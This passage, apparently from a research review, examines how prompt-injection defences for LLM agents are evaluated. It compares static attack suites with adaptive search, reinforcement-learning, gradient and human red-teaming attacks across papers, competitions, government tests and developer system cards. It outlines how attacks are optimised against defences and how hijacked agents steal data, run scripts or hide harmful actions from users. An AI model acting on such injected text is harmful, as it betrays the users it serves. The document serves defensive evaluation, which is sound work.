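- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with a harmless substitute request. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, planted text probably caused them.

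The attacks all repeat a loop in which the attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores the target's responses and uses the most promising candidates to propose the next ones. In the search version, one language model writes the candidates and another rates the results from 1 to 10. The reinforcement learning version also retrains the attacking model on what worked. The gradient version calculates which small changes to the text would make the harmful output more likely. In the human version, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

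Nasr and colleagues chose the automated attack they expected to work best against each defence. For eight of the twelve, they chose the search, which could make up to 800 queries for each of 80 AgentDojo cases. The table gives the success rate of AgentDojo's standard static attack and then that of the search. MetaSecAlign has its own column because it is a trained model.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama-3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
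|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 25% → 100% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 31% → 94% | 6% → 94% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 64% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 99% | 4% → 95% |
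| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 33% → 82% | 4% → 82% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 23% → 95% | 0% → 84% |

MetaSecAlign's developers reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's static attacks. Nasr and colleagues measured 5% on their own selection of cases, and 96% when they used the search.

Reinforcement learning defeated the other four defences. It succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO, compared with 96% for the gradient attack, and in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the reinforcement learning attack made the protected model perform the attacker's task instead of the user's with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to fool the scorer without achieving its goal.

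In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69% and the static attack in none. But the human figure combines up to several hundred people per scenario, whereas the search ran once. The best person who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%, and two others who attempted all 29 succeeded in fewer than the search did.

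The study leaves out defences such as CaMeL, which plan an agent's actions before the agent reads any untrusted data. Most of the chosen attacks could not succeed against such a design, but it limits the tasks the agent can do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing these designs with attackers who know the security policy.

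### The same search with no defence

The search also succeeded far more often than the static attack on models with no added defence, so the gap between their success rates does not measure how badly a defence failed. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the seven added defences reduced the average success rate from 30% to 17% for the static attack and from 100% to 90% for the search. They gave some protection against both attacks, but far too little against the search.

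The static attack had already exposed several weak defences. On Gemini, five of the seven defences let through at least 15% of static attacks, and Spotlighting did barely better than no defence at all. Nasr and colleagues highlight a static attack success rate of 1% for Spotlighting, but that result was on MetaSecAlign, where the rate was only 5% without Spotlighting.

Static attacks never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A filter that did nothing could therefore get a perfect score if it were tested only on that model. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections for each defence, found the same problem on Claude Haiku 4.5, where the static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence.

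Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences do not make a model more robust. This fits the results for three of the models, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. The search's results vary considerably between runs, so repeated runs would help show how much of that drop is due to Spotlighting.

PIGuard resisted the search best on average, but the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks with it. On Gemini, the completion rate fell from 74% without a defence to 39% with PIGuard. Successful attacks also took longer to find, with a median of 46 queries against the filter and 13 against the undefended model.

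### Attackers with access to the model's weights

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences on agents built from two small open-weight models. The attacker could read the weights of the agent and of any detector. For each of 100 test cases, the attack added text to the planted instruction and adjusted that text to make the agent more likely to use the attacker's tool. If there was a detector, the attack also adjusted the text to get past it.

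The original attacks succeeded in 56% of cases on the undefended Vicuna-7B agent, and the best defence reduced this to 12%. On the Llama3-8B agent, they succeeded in 9% of cases without a defence and in fewer with one. The fitted attacks succeeded in more than half of the cases against every defence on both agents. One trained detector flagged 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the fitted ones on Vicuna and 10% on Llama.

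The original attacks succeeded only 9% of the time on the undefended Llama agent, and completely bypassing a defence would only restore that rate. Most of the rise to over 50% must therefore come from the optimised attacks being stronger in general. Zhan and colleagues do not report how often the optimised attacks succeed on an undefended agent, so we cannot tell from their results how much the defences hindered the attacker. They also did not measure how the defences affected ordinary tasks.

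### Eight defences for Gemini

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind made a more even comparison in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* by using the same attack methods in both conditions. In their test, a user asks Gemini 2.0 to summarise a calendar event that contains planted instructions. The attacker wants the model to copy the user's passport number from earlier in the conversation into the event. The same planted text has to work across 500 conversations the attacker has not seen.

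They used three search methods:

- Tree search keeps the texts whose results come closest to the attacker's goal.
- Actor-critic uses one model to write the text and another to suggest improvements.
- Beam search adds random fragments and keeps those that make the harmful action more likely.

In the non-adaptive condition, Shi and colleagues used each method to search for an attack text against Gemini with no defence, then tried the results on the defended model. In the adaptive condition, they ran each method's search directly against the defended model. The table shows the success rate of the best method in each condition.

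| Defence | Non-adaptive | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Another model paraphrases the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning after the retrieved text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| The model checks the data and its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier that reads the retrieved data and the response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
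| Classifier that reads the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Adaptive attacks raised the best success rate against six defences and lowered it against two. The two falls were large, so the average rose only from 54.8% to 55.7%. An attacker who used the better type of attack against each defence would have averaged 65.5%. Across the 24 combinations of method and defence, the adaptive attack did better than the non-adaptive one in 15, equally well in one and worse in eight.

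Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences mislead the attacker's search without making the model safer, as had happened with image classifiers. Searching against the undefended model gives a clearer signal, and the resulting text may still work once the defence is in place. They therefore recommend testing with attacks developed against the defended model and attacks developed against the undefended one.

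An adaptive attack can also do poorly because of the test's rules. AutoDojo's attacks sometimes did worse than the static ones, especially against weak defences, because the benchmark requires every new injection to differ from the static attacks it starts from. *RAISED* (2026) tested its defence with an adaptive attack that learns from its successes, but in most configurations the attack never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to static attacks.

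### Training on known attacks

Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks against earlier versions, paired with safe responses. Shi and colleagues then replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. Gemini 2.5 looked less robust when they searched for new attacks against it.

| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
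|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success fell by an average of 47 percentage points, so the training helped, even with the calendar tool, which was not in the training data. But an attacker can choose the best method, and tree search still succeeded in 94.6% of the calendar conversations. Shi and colleagues write that without the new searches they would have overestimated the model's robustness. The replayed prompts used different tools from the new searches, so comparing the two sets of results does not measure the overestimate exactly.

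Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 reduced tree search's success rate on the calendar task to 6.2%, compared with 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 with the warning. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning may suit this simple test too well. It tells the model not to reveal private information, which would also hinder users who want to share some.

Nasr and colleagues explain that training on a fixed collection of attacks often fails because the collection covers only a few ways of phrasing an attack, and the model learns to recognise those. Most of their successful attacks on the trained defences imitated messages from the system itself. Image researchers had the same problem with attacks computed before training. Training became much more effective when they searched for new attacks against the current model at every step, although this protected only against the kinds of attack the search could find.

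Training a model on newly generated attacks does not reliably protect it against unfamiliar ones if the generated attacks are all alike. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* describes a pilot experiment that trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on attacks from a learning attacker, which settled on two templates. After the training, the attack success rate for one unfamiliar family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, although the average over five unfamiliar families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. The share of ordinary tasks the model completed also fell, from 61.9% to 49.5%.

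### Reasoning about the user's task

RETA, the defence proposed in the same study, trains an agent to check before each action whether the action follows from the user's request, which an attacker cannot change by rewording the planted text. Training rewards the simulated attacker for finding new strategies as well as for succeeding, which discourages it from repeating one template.

The researchers first tested existing defences, recording for each one the highest success rate among the static attacks and the highest among the adaptive ones. On Qwen3-4B, these rates averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

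The two figures come from different sets of test cases. The static attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks were too resource-intensive to run on that many and ran on only 40. The researchers chose these 40 because simple attacks had already succeeded on them when the model had no defence. This makes the test demanding for the defence, but some of the gap may arise because these cases are easier to attack. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would show how much of the gap this explains.

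The average success rates over all attacks give a different picture from the highest rates. The table shows them for Qwen3-4B.

| Defence | Static attacks, 420 cases | Adaptive attacks, 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| Data Sentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% |
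| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% |

Without a defence, the adaptive attacks did no better on average than the static ones, even on the vulnerable cases. The large increases were against PIGuard, PromptGuard and MELON, which look for signs of an injection. Of the existing defences, PIGuard had the lowest average under static attacks and the highest under adaptive ones, and the same was true on Llama.

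RETA had the lowest average attack success rate under adaptive attacks on both models, with 3.75% on Llama. Its worst result was 7.5% (three successes in 40 cases), for a search attack on Qwen3-4B. If those cases were a random sample, this result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. The agent completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks with RETA and 61.9% without it.

The same search attack succeeded in 57.5% of cases with no defence and in 50.0% after reinforcement learning on static attacks alone. Training on the more varied generated attacks reduced the success rate to 17.5%, and adding the reasoning step reduced it to 7.5%. RETA's developers chose and ran these attacks themselves, so attackers who set out to break it might do better.

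### What the gaps include

A fitted attack usually gets more tries than a static one, and often more access to the target. In Nasr and colleagues' study, the search had access to each filter's confidence score that a text was an attack, which a real attacker might not have. Zhan and colleagues' attacker could read the model's weights.

An attacker can defeat a defence through extra effort, without adapting to it. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tested six defences that aim to stop people from retraining open-weight models for harmful purposes. In all 72 runs with a defence, continuing the same retraining for longer made the model more harmful. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that using the same test sets and judges does not give attackers equal resources, and that many evaluations keep each attack's original search settings.

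The MELON results come closest to separating the effect of knowing the defence from the other advantages of an adaptive attack. On Llama-3.3 70B, the static attack succeeded in 23% of cases. A search run without knowledge of MELON succeeded in 76%, and one run with full knowledge of it succeeded in 95%. Knowing the defence therefore added about 19 percentage points. The other 53 came from the search, which combined more tries, feedback and better-written attacks.

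Reporting the best of several attacks also widens the gap between static and adaptive results when the adaptive sample is small. Suppose every attack, static or adaptive, has a true success rate of 30%, and their results are independent. The best of five static attacks on 420 cases would score about 33% on average, and the best of six adaptive attacks on 40 cases about 39%, so chance alone would produce a gap of about six points. An attacker can choose the best method, but testers should use one set of results to choose it and another to score it, as Bhatti and Vaddina did.

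These problems matter less when testers compare two defences under the same attacks. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tested two prompting defences on Llama-3.1-8B with 300 HarmBench requests. Static attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against a reminder to behave safely and 7.0% against spotlighting, a difference well within chance. An adaptive attacker succeeded 16.3% of the time against the reminder and 31.3% against spotlighting. Any advantages the adaptive attacker had applied to both defences, so this gap reflects a real difference between them that the static scores did not show.

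### How much an attacker should be allowed to spend

Nasr and colleagues give the attacker ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works. They leave the question of how much computing power it takes to break one for later research. Computer security has long assumed that attackers know a system's design and have considerable resources. A defence may still rely on a calculation that no existing computer could finish, as encryption does, but Nasr and colleagues do not consider a system secure if an attacker can break it by running a cluster of graphics processors for a day.

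Two papers give reasons for assuming that attackers have realistic budgets. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues that attackers have limited computing power and want a return on it, so a defence can succeed by making attacks too expensive. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) adds that each query costs money and that repeated suspicious queries may expose the attacker. It therefore gives every attack it compares the same number of queries.

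Both approaches are reasonable, but they support different claims. A successful attack with a large budget shows that a defence can be broken, but not that it is useless against attackers who give up after a few attempts. Nasr and colleagues broke all four filters they tested, yet they accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers.

The attacks in these studies often needed few queries or little money. Successful attacks in Nasr and colleagues' search took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. Shi and colleagues found highly successful attacks on the undefended Gemini 2.0 for less than $10 each, and one such text could target many users. Those prices would deter few serious attackers. A provider could make the search harder by detecting and blocking repeated attempts, but the automated attacks in these two studies did not have to evade such monitoring.

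## Competitions, government tests and developers' own reports

Government evaluators also tailor new attacks to particular models. An early example is *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published in January 2025 and last updated that December. It describes tests of an agent built on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. "Hijacking" here means an indirect prompt injection that makes an agent do something harmful.

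The upgraded model resisted known attacks much better than the previous version did, and the strongest of them succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then developed new attacks against this particular model, using a random subset of the user tasks in Workspace, AgentDojo's office environment. On Workspace tasks they had set aside for testing, the strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases.

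The held-out tasks guard against attacks that work only on the tasks used to develop them. They do not show how much of the rise came from fitting the attacks to this model and how much from writing better attacks in general. Running the new attacks on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet would help separate the two.

The new attacks, like the old ones, were fixed during the final measurement. They also succeeded in AgentDojo's other three environments, although the red-teamers had written them for Workspace. A fixed list can therefore be very informative if its authors have just fitted it to the current model. When the next model comes out, the list becomes an ordinary static suite and may become outdated as quickly as the one that gave 11%.

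CAISI also found gaps in the attackers' goals in AgentDojo and added three kinds: running a program from an untrusted address, stealing data in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails. The agent often complied with all three. A suite without such goals would have given no evidence about whether the agent would comply with them, however many attacks it contained.

Across five attacker goals, the average success rate was 57%. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose only to 80%, a sign that some cases were much harder than others. The average does not show how the goals differed in success rate and potential harm. Getting the agent to run a malicious script had a high success rate and could enable many other attacks, while bulk data theft succeeded less often but would be far more serious than a stray email.

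### A public competition against 13 models

Gray Swan, a security company, later ran a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. UK AISI and several AI developers sponsored it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, after removing exact duplicates.

Each of the 41 scenarios puts an agent in the middle of a task, such as sorting emails, fixing code or using a web page through its screen. The participant writes one piece of text that the agent will read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeds only if the agent takes a specified harmful action and its final message to the user gives no sign of it. A program checks the action and a language model checks the message.

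Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and submitted only 67,634 attacks. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, which gives an overall rate of 3.2%, while dividing by submissions would give 12.8%. The true rate per attempt may be slightly higher than 3.2%, because a successful attack that nobody submitted counts as a failure.

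Every model failed at least once. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 (about 12,000 attempts) to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro (about 19,600 attempts). The result for Opus 4.5 is much less reassuring when counted by scenario, because at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds (35%). Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37.

The concealment requirement lowers the rates. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final message passed the second check in only about half of those. For a company worried about stolen data, the 16% is more relevant, since the data has been stolen whether or not the agent mentions it.

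The number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts on every model, so participants had not run out of successful attacks when the competition ended. Many of these attacks, however, may have been rewordings of earlier ones. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that pretended the agent was inside a simulation, and together these worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

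### How attacks transferred between models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues built a fixed suite of 2,679 attacks by sampling up to nine successful ones for each combination of model and scenario. They ran each attack once on all 13 models and two others. For models that cannot read images, they ran only the 2,449 attacks that do not need them. The results form a matrix with a row for each model the attacks originally succeeded against and a column for each model they were later run on.

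Many attacks failed when replayed against the model they had originally beaten. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again, about the same share as for several weaker models. Jain and colleagues also found, in a smaller replay experiment, that a collection of previously successful attacks scores well below 100% on its original target.

Transfer to other models depended heavily on the source.

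| Model the attacks originally beat | Attacks in the suite | Success rate on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% on Opus 4.5, above 10% on all the rest |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit basic weaknesses in how language models follow instructions, which many models share. Attacks on vulnerable models can rely on simpler tricks that stronger models have learned to ignore. Selection could also produce much of the same pattern. Opus 4.5 is harder to beat than Qwen3, so an attack that beats it is likely to be stronger against other models too.

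Two features of the competition may exaggerate the asymmetry. Participants could develop an attack on one model and then adapt it to another, so some attacks that beat Opus 4.5 may already have beaten weaker models. The 44 attacks also come only from scenarios in which Opus 4.5 failed, and those scenarios may be hard for other models too. Comparing attacks from different sources within the same scenarios would remove the second problem.

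The pattern does not hold for every pair of models. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.6 rarely worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weaker model overall. Attacks that succeed against a robust model are a good starting point for a suite, but they may miss weaknesses specific to the target.

### Choosing the source of a suite

A model's score can depend on which model the attacks came from. Opus 4.5 would have an attack success rate of 0% on a suite of the 276 attacks that beat Qwen3, and at least 12% on a suite of the 150 that beat Sonnet 4.5, so the larger suite would be less informative. Testers who want to find failures in a robust model should therefore take attacks from models that are at least as robust.

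Successful attacks on such models are scarce. Of the 2,679 attacks in the combined suite, 1,460 came from successes against five models, and only 44 came from successes against Opus 4.5. An average over the whole suite therefore mostly measures resistance to attacks that beat weaker models. Reporting a separate success rate for the attacks from each source model would make this visible.

Including attacks in the suite that already succeeded against a model can also distort that model's score. Opus 4.5 failed on 2.5% of the combined suite, or about 67 attacks. At least 22 of those failures came from the 44 attacks that had succeeded against it in the competition, which make up less than 2% of the suite. Without those 44, its failure rate would be at most about 1.7%. A new model that nobody attacked in the competition would therefore have an advantage over Opus 4.5 in a direct comparison.

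If a model is more robust than all earlier ones, attacks developed against those earlier models won't test it hard enough, so testers have to attack it directly.

### Limits of competition results

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions because they show what dedicated people can find in models that already resist known attacks. Successful attacks are good evidence that weaknesses exist, but the success rates are harder to interpret.

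A success rate per attempt averages over participants at every skill level. The 50 most active participants, about 11% of the total, produced roughly 88% of the activity. One person's attempts tend to be similar, so the effective sample is much smaller than 271,588 attempts. The 95% interval that Dziemian and colleagues give for scenarios with software tools, 4.68% to 4.96%, is therefore too narrow. A different group of 50 highly active participants might have produced a rate well outside it.

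Participants chose which models to attack, and prizes may have drawn them to those that seemed easy to beat. The organisers tried to limit this by hiding the models' names and randomising which one each person saw first. Most models faced between 130 and 160 people, and attack success rates were not clearly higher for models with more attackers. The number of attempts still varied, and the attackers' skill may have too.

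Attackers had unusually good information under the rules. They could read the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. A real attacker would have to guess much of this. But each attack was a single text, so attackers could not respond to the agent within the conversation. The organisers also asked providers to switch off separate filters, so the results describe the models and not the products built around them. Most models that can reason before answering ran with reasoning off, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with it on.

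Because of the generous access, Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks of this kind. Their own replay contradicts this, since 45% of the saved attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro after the competition, compared with 8.5% of attempts during it. An attacker who starts with the most effective known attacks can do far better than the average participant, even with one try.

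### Anthropic's attack tests

Developers report attack tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give false confidence. It reports both fixed and adaptive tests of prompt injection. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade in November, so the results below are for the previous version.

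| Test | What the testers prepared beforehand | Attempts | Successes against Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 1,804 attack texts from competitions | 7,124 runs | 0.1% after one attempt, 1.0% after 15 |
| Coding, earlier attacker | An attacking program trained on the same 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | A program trained for longer on more varied attacks | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios |
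| Computer use | An attacking program optimised on the same 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Web browsing | Attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios |

These results exclude Anthropic's "probes", which inspect incoming data for injected instructions. They do include another safeguard, which complicates the scores by having an older model, Opus 4.8, answer in place of Fable 5.1 when a classifier suspects that a request is related to cyberattacks.

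For the benchmark, Gray Swan chose attacks that had transferred well between models. Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitions had not targeted, because targeted models do worse on attacks tailored to them. This makes the comparison fairer, but every score therefore measures resistance to attacks written for some other model. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 is its most robust model yet on this benchmark. The attack success rate after 15 attempts was 1.0%, compared with 4.8% for Opus 5 and 9.2% for the best model from another company. The other companies' models may have had additional safeguards, since Gray Swan tested them through their public services.

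### The same scenarios with a stronger attacker

The coding tests use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human red-teamers. Gray Swan trained the earlier version against older Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the newer ones. This fixed the program that writes the attacks, rather than the attack texts. An attacker trained against Fable 5.1 might do better.

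Gray Swan then built a stronger version, optimised on the same 40 scenarios. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against four models, all with reasoning switched on.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

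Both attackers had the same scenarios and number of attempts, so a larger attack budget during the test cannot explain the increase. The ranking also changed. Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker, but it was the weakest of the four models against the stronger one. A developer with only the earlier results would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model needed more protection.

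Anthropic regards the stronger test as a stress test, not a forecast of real attacks. The attacker practised on the test scenarios and could make 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker would usually know less about the target and risk being detected with every attempt.

The fallback explains much of Fable 5.1's score. About 64% of its requests in the stronger test went to Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks came from those requests, and none from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. By these figures, Opus 4.8 failed on roughly nine in ten of the requests it answered. This does not establish that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the same requests, because the classifier may have passed on the more dangerous ones. Running the whole test with the fallback switched off would show whether it does.

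On the fixed benchmark, Opus 4.8 answered 1,653 of Fable 5.1's runs and failed once, a rate of 0.06%. The two tests use different scenarios, and the attacker may have trained on Opus 4.8 or a close relative, so comparing the results does not isolate the effect of adaptation. The comparison does show that a model can fail 0.06% of the time on a well-made fixed suite and nearly 90% of the time against an attacker who has practised.

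### Small counts and older targets

In the computer-use test, Fable 5.1 failed in two of 2,800 attempts and Opus 5 in five, a difference that Anthropic attributes to chance. Opus 5's failures all came from one scenario, while Fable 5.1's came from two, so Fable 5.1 looks better by attempts but worse by scenarios. Anthropic reports both counts throughout, which lets readers see such reversals.

The browsing test replays attacks found against Opus 4.7, although Anthropic includes it among its tests of robustness on different products. Of the 29 successful attacks against Fable 5.1, 20 came when Opus 4.8 answered. Opus 4.8 handled about 11% of the 1,100 attempts, so it failed in roughly 17% of them, while Fable 5.1 failed in about 1% of the attempts it handled alone. One would expect this difference if attacks developed on Opus 4.7 transfer best to its immediate successor, but the classifier's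 selection of requests could also contribute.

No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with "auto mode", which adds the probes and a check on the agent's actions. If the 110 scenarios were a random sample, the 95% upper limit on the share of scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts succeeds would be 2.7%. The attackers had not practised against auto mode, so this limit would not apply to an attacker who had.

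The previous cards contained an error that affects comparisons over time. Gray Swan found that runs labelled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models had allowed the models to reason before answering. Anthropic has corrected the published scores in the Fable 5.1 card.

Later the same month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that the new model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. This comparison needs absolute rates, because a model that outperforms Opus 5 could fail very rarely or very often, depending on the test. Opus 5 failed in 0.4% of single attempts on the fixed benchmark and in 91% of attempts against the stronger coding attacker.

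### Google's catalogue of known attacks

*Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google tests the defences of Gemini in products such as Gmail and Docs. Google collects attacks from its own red-teamers, automated searches, outside researchers who receive rewards, and public reports. It reproduces each attack, removes duplicates and adds the rest to a catalogue. A program then generates variants, which Google uses to train and test its defences.

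Google measures an improvement by running the same attacks with the defence switched on and with it switched off. The difference shows how much the defence helps against those attacks. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often but gives no success rates, attack budgets or numbers of attempts, so outsiders cannot judge the size of the improvement.

Google keeps separate sets of attack variants for training and validation, which prevents a defence from passing by memorising exact texts. But both sets come from the same catalogue, so a filter could learn to recognise every family of attacks in it, do well on the validation set and still miss a new family. The search for new attacks is meant to find such families, but the fixed tests can include them only after they are discovered. Shi and colleagues' new searches on Gemini 2.5, for example, found weaknesses that remained after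 similar training.

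## Tests and designs that support stronger claims

Live attacks share a limit with static suites. When testers attack a target and fail, they learn only that those attackers did not succeed with that budget. Let $A$ be the set of attackers tried, $B$ the largest budget tried and $R(a,b)$ the success rate of attacker $a$ with budget $b$. Then

$$\max_{a\in A,\;b\le B} R(a,b)\;\le\;\sup_{a,\,b} R(a,b).$$

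Apart from sampling error, the tests measure the worst result found by the attackers tried, which is a lower bound on the true worst case. Adding attackers can raise that bound but can't show that it has reached the true worst case.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, describe the same problem for image classifiers. A high robustness score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and the standard test does not show which. They run a large pool of attacks and keep, for each image, the smallest change that fools the classifier. This gives the worst case for that pool, but an attack outside it might still succeed with a smaller change.

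### Risk as a function of effort

A test that allows ten attempts per request records the same failure whether the attack succeeds on the first attempt or the tenth. *Risk Under Pressure* separates these cases by plotting the success rate against the computation used in the attack. A language model with $N$ parameters needs about $2NL$ arithmetic operations to process $L$ tokens (words or parts of words). The method adds up the operations of the target, the judge and any attacking model, and stops counting for a request once the attack has succeeded. Each step limit $\lambda$ gives one point on a "risk-compute curve", which plots $\hat R(\lambda)$, the share of requests for which the attack has succeeded within $\lambda$ steps, against $\bar C(\lambda)$, the average computation per request up to then.

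The experimenters ran three attacks on 200 HarmBench requests, with up to ten steps per request and ten random seeds. The template attack disguises the request in one of eight ways, chosen at random at each step. The rewriting attack is PAIR. The suffix attack, GCG, uses the target's weights and tests 128 changes per step to a string that follows the request. For each attack, the table shows the compute used per request, in trillions of operations, by the time half of the requests had succeeded. The success rate after ten steps is in brackets.

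| Target | Templates | Rewriting | Suffix search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 20.0 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 (94%) | 38.9 (97%) | 399.7 (73%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 21.2 (86%) | 31.3 (98%) | Never reached half (36%) |
| The same Qwen3 with extra safety training | 24.5 (83%) | 44.8 (75%) | 189.0 (67%) |

Breaking the larger Qwen2.5 model with suffix search took 20 times as much compute as breaking the smaller one, but only 2.8 times as much with templates. Much of the 20-fold increase comes from running a model with about 15 times as many parameters. An attacker who can choose between the two methods would use templates, against which size gave little protection.

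Extra safety training made Qwen3 more resistant to rewriting and less resistant to suffix search. Under rewriting, though, the original model was safer at small budgets and the retrained one at larger budgets, so a test at a single budget could support either ranking. Scionis and colleagues found similar instability when they varied the maximum change allowed to an image. On one standard image set, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking.

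The absolute compute figures are less reliable than the comparisons. The formula includes the judge's compute in the attack total, and the judge has 8 billion parameters and processes at least 1,800 tokens per answer on average. One judgement therefore takes about 29 trillion operations, but the table lists only 8.2 trillion for the whole template attack on the smallest model. The table must be based on different lengths or a different formula from the ones described.

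### Beyond the tested budget

Ten steps is a small budget, and a curve can change direction beyond it. In one experiment in *Risk Under Pressure*, the attacker developed suffixes on one model and replayed them on another, Qwen3-8B. Success rose over the first few steps and then levelled off at 15%, however much more computation went into the suffixes. Anyone who had extended the early part of the curve would have predicted too high a rate. (The paper names Qwen2.5-0.5B as the source model in its results but a different model in its description of the set-up.)

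A flat curve can also mislead in the other direction, because a better attacker may appear, as happened in Anthropic's coding tests. Extrapolation is safest when the attacker only repeats the same random procedure, as in Feng and colleagues' forecasts. *Risk Under Pressure* tested no attacks that adapted to a particular defence, and it predicts that adaptive attacks would make the models look weaker. Testers should therefore end the measured curve at the largest budget they tried and label any extension a forecast for the same attack.

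### Cost per success

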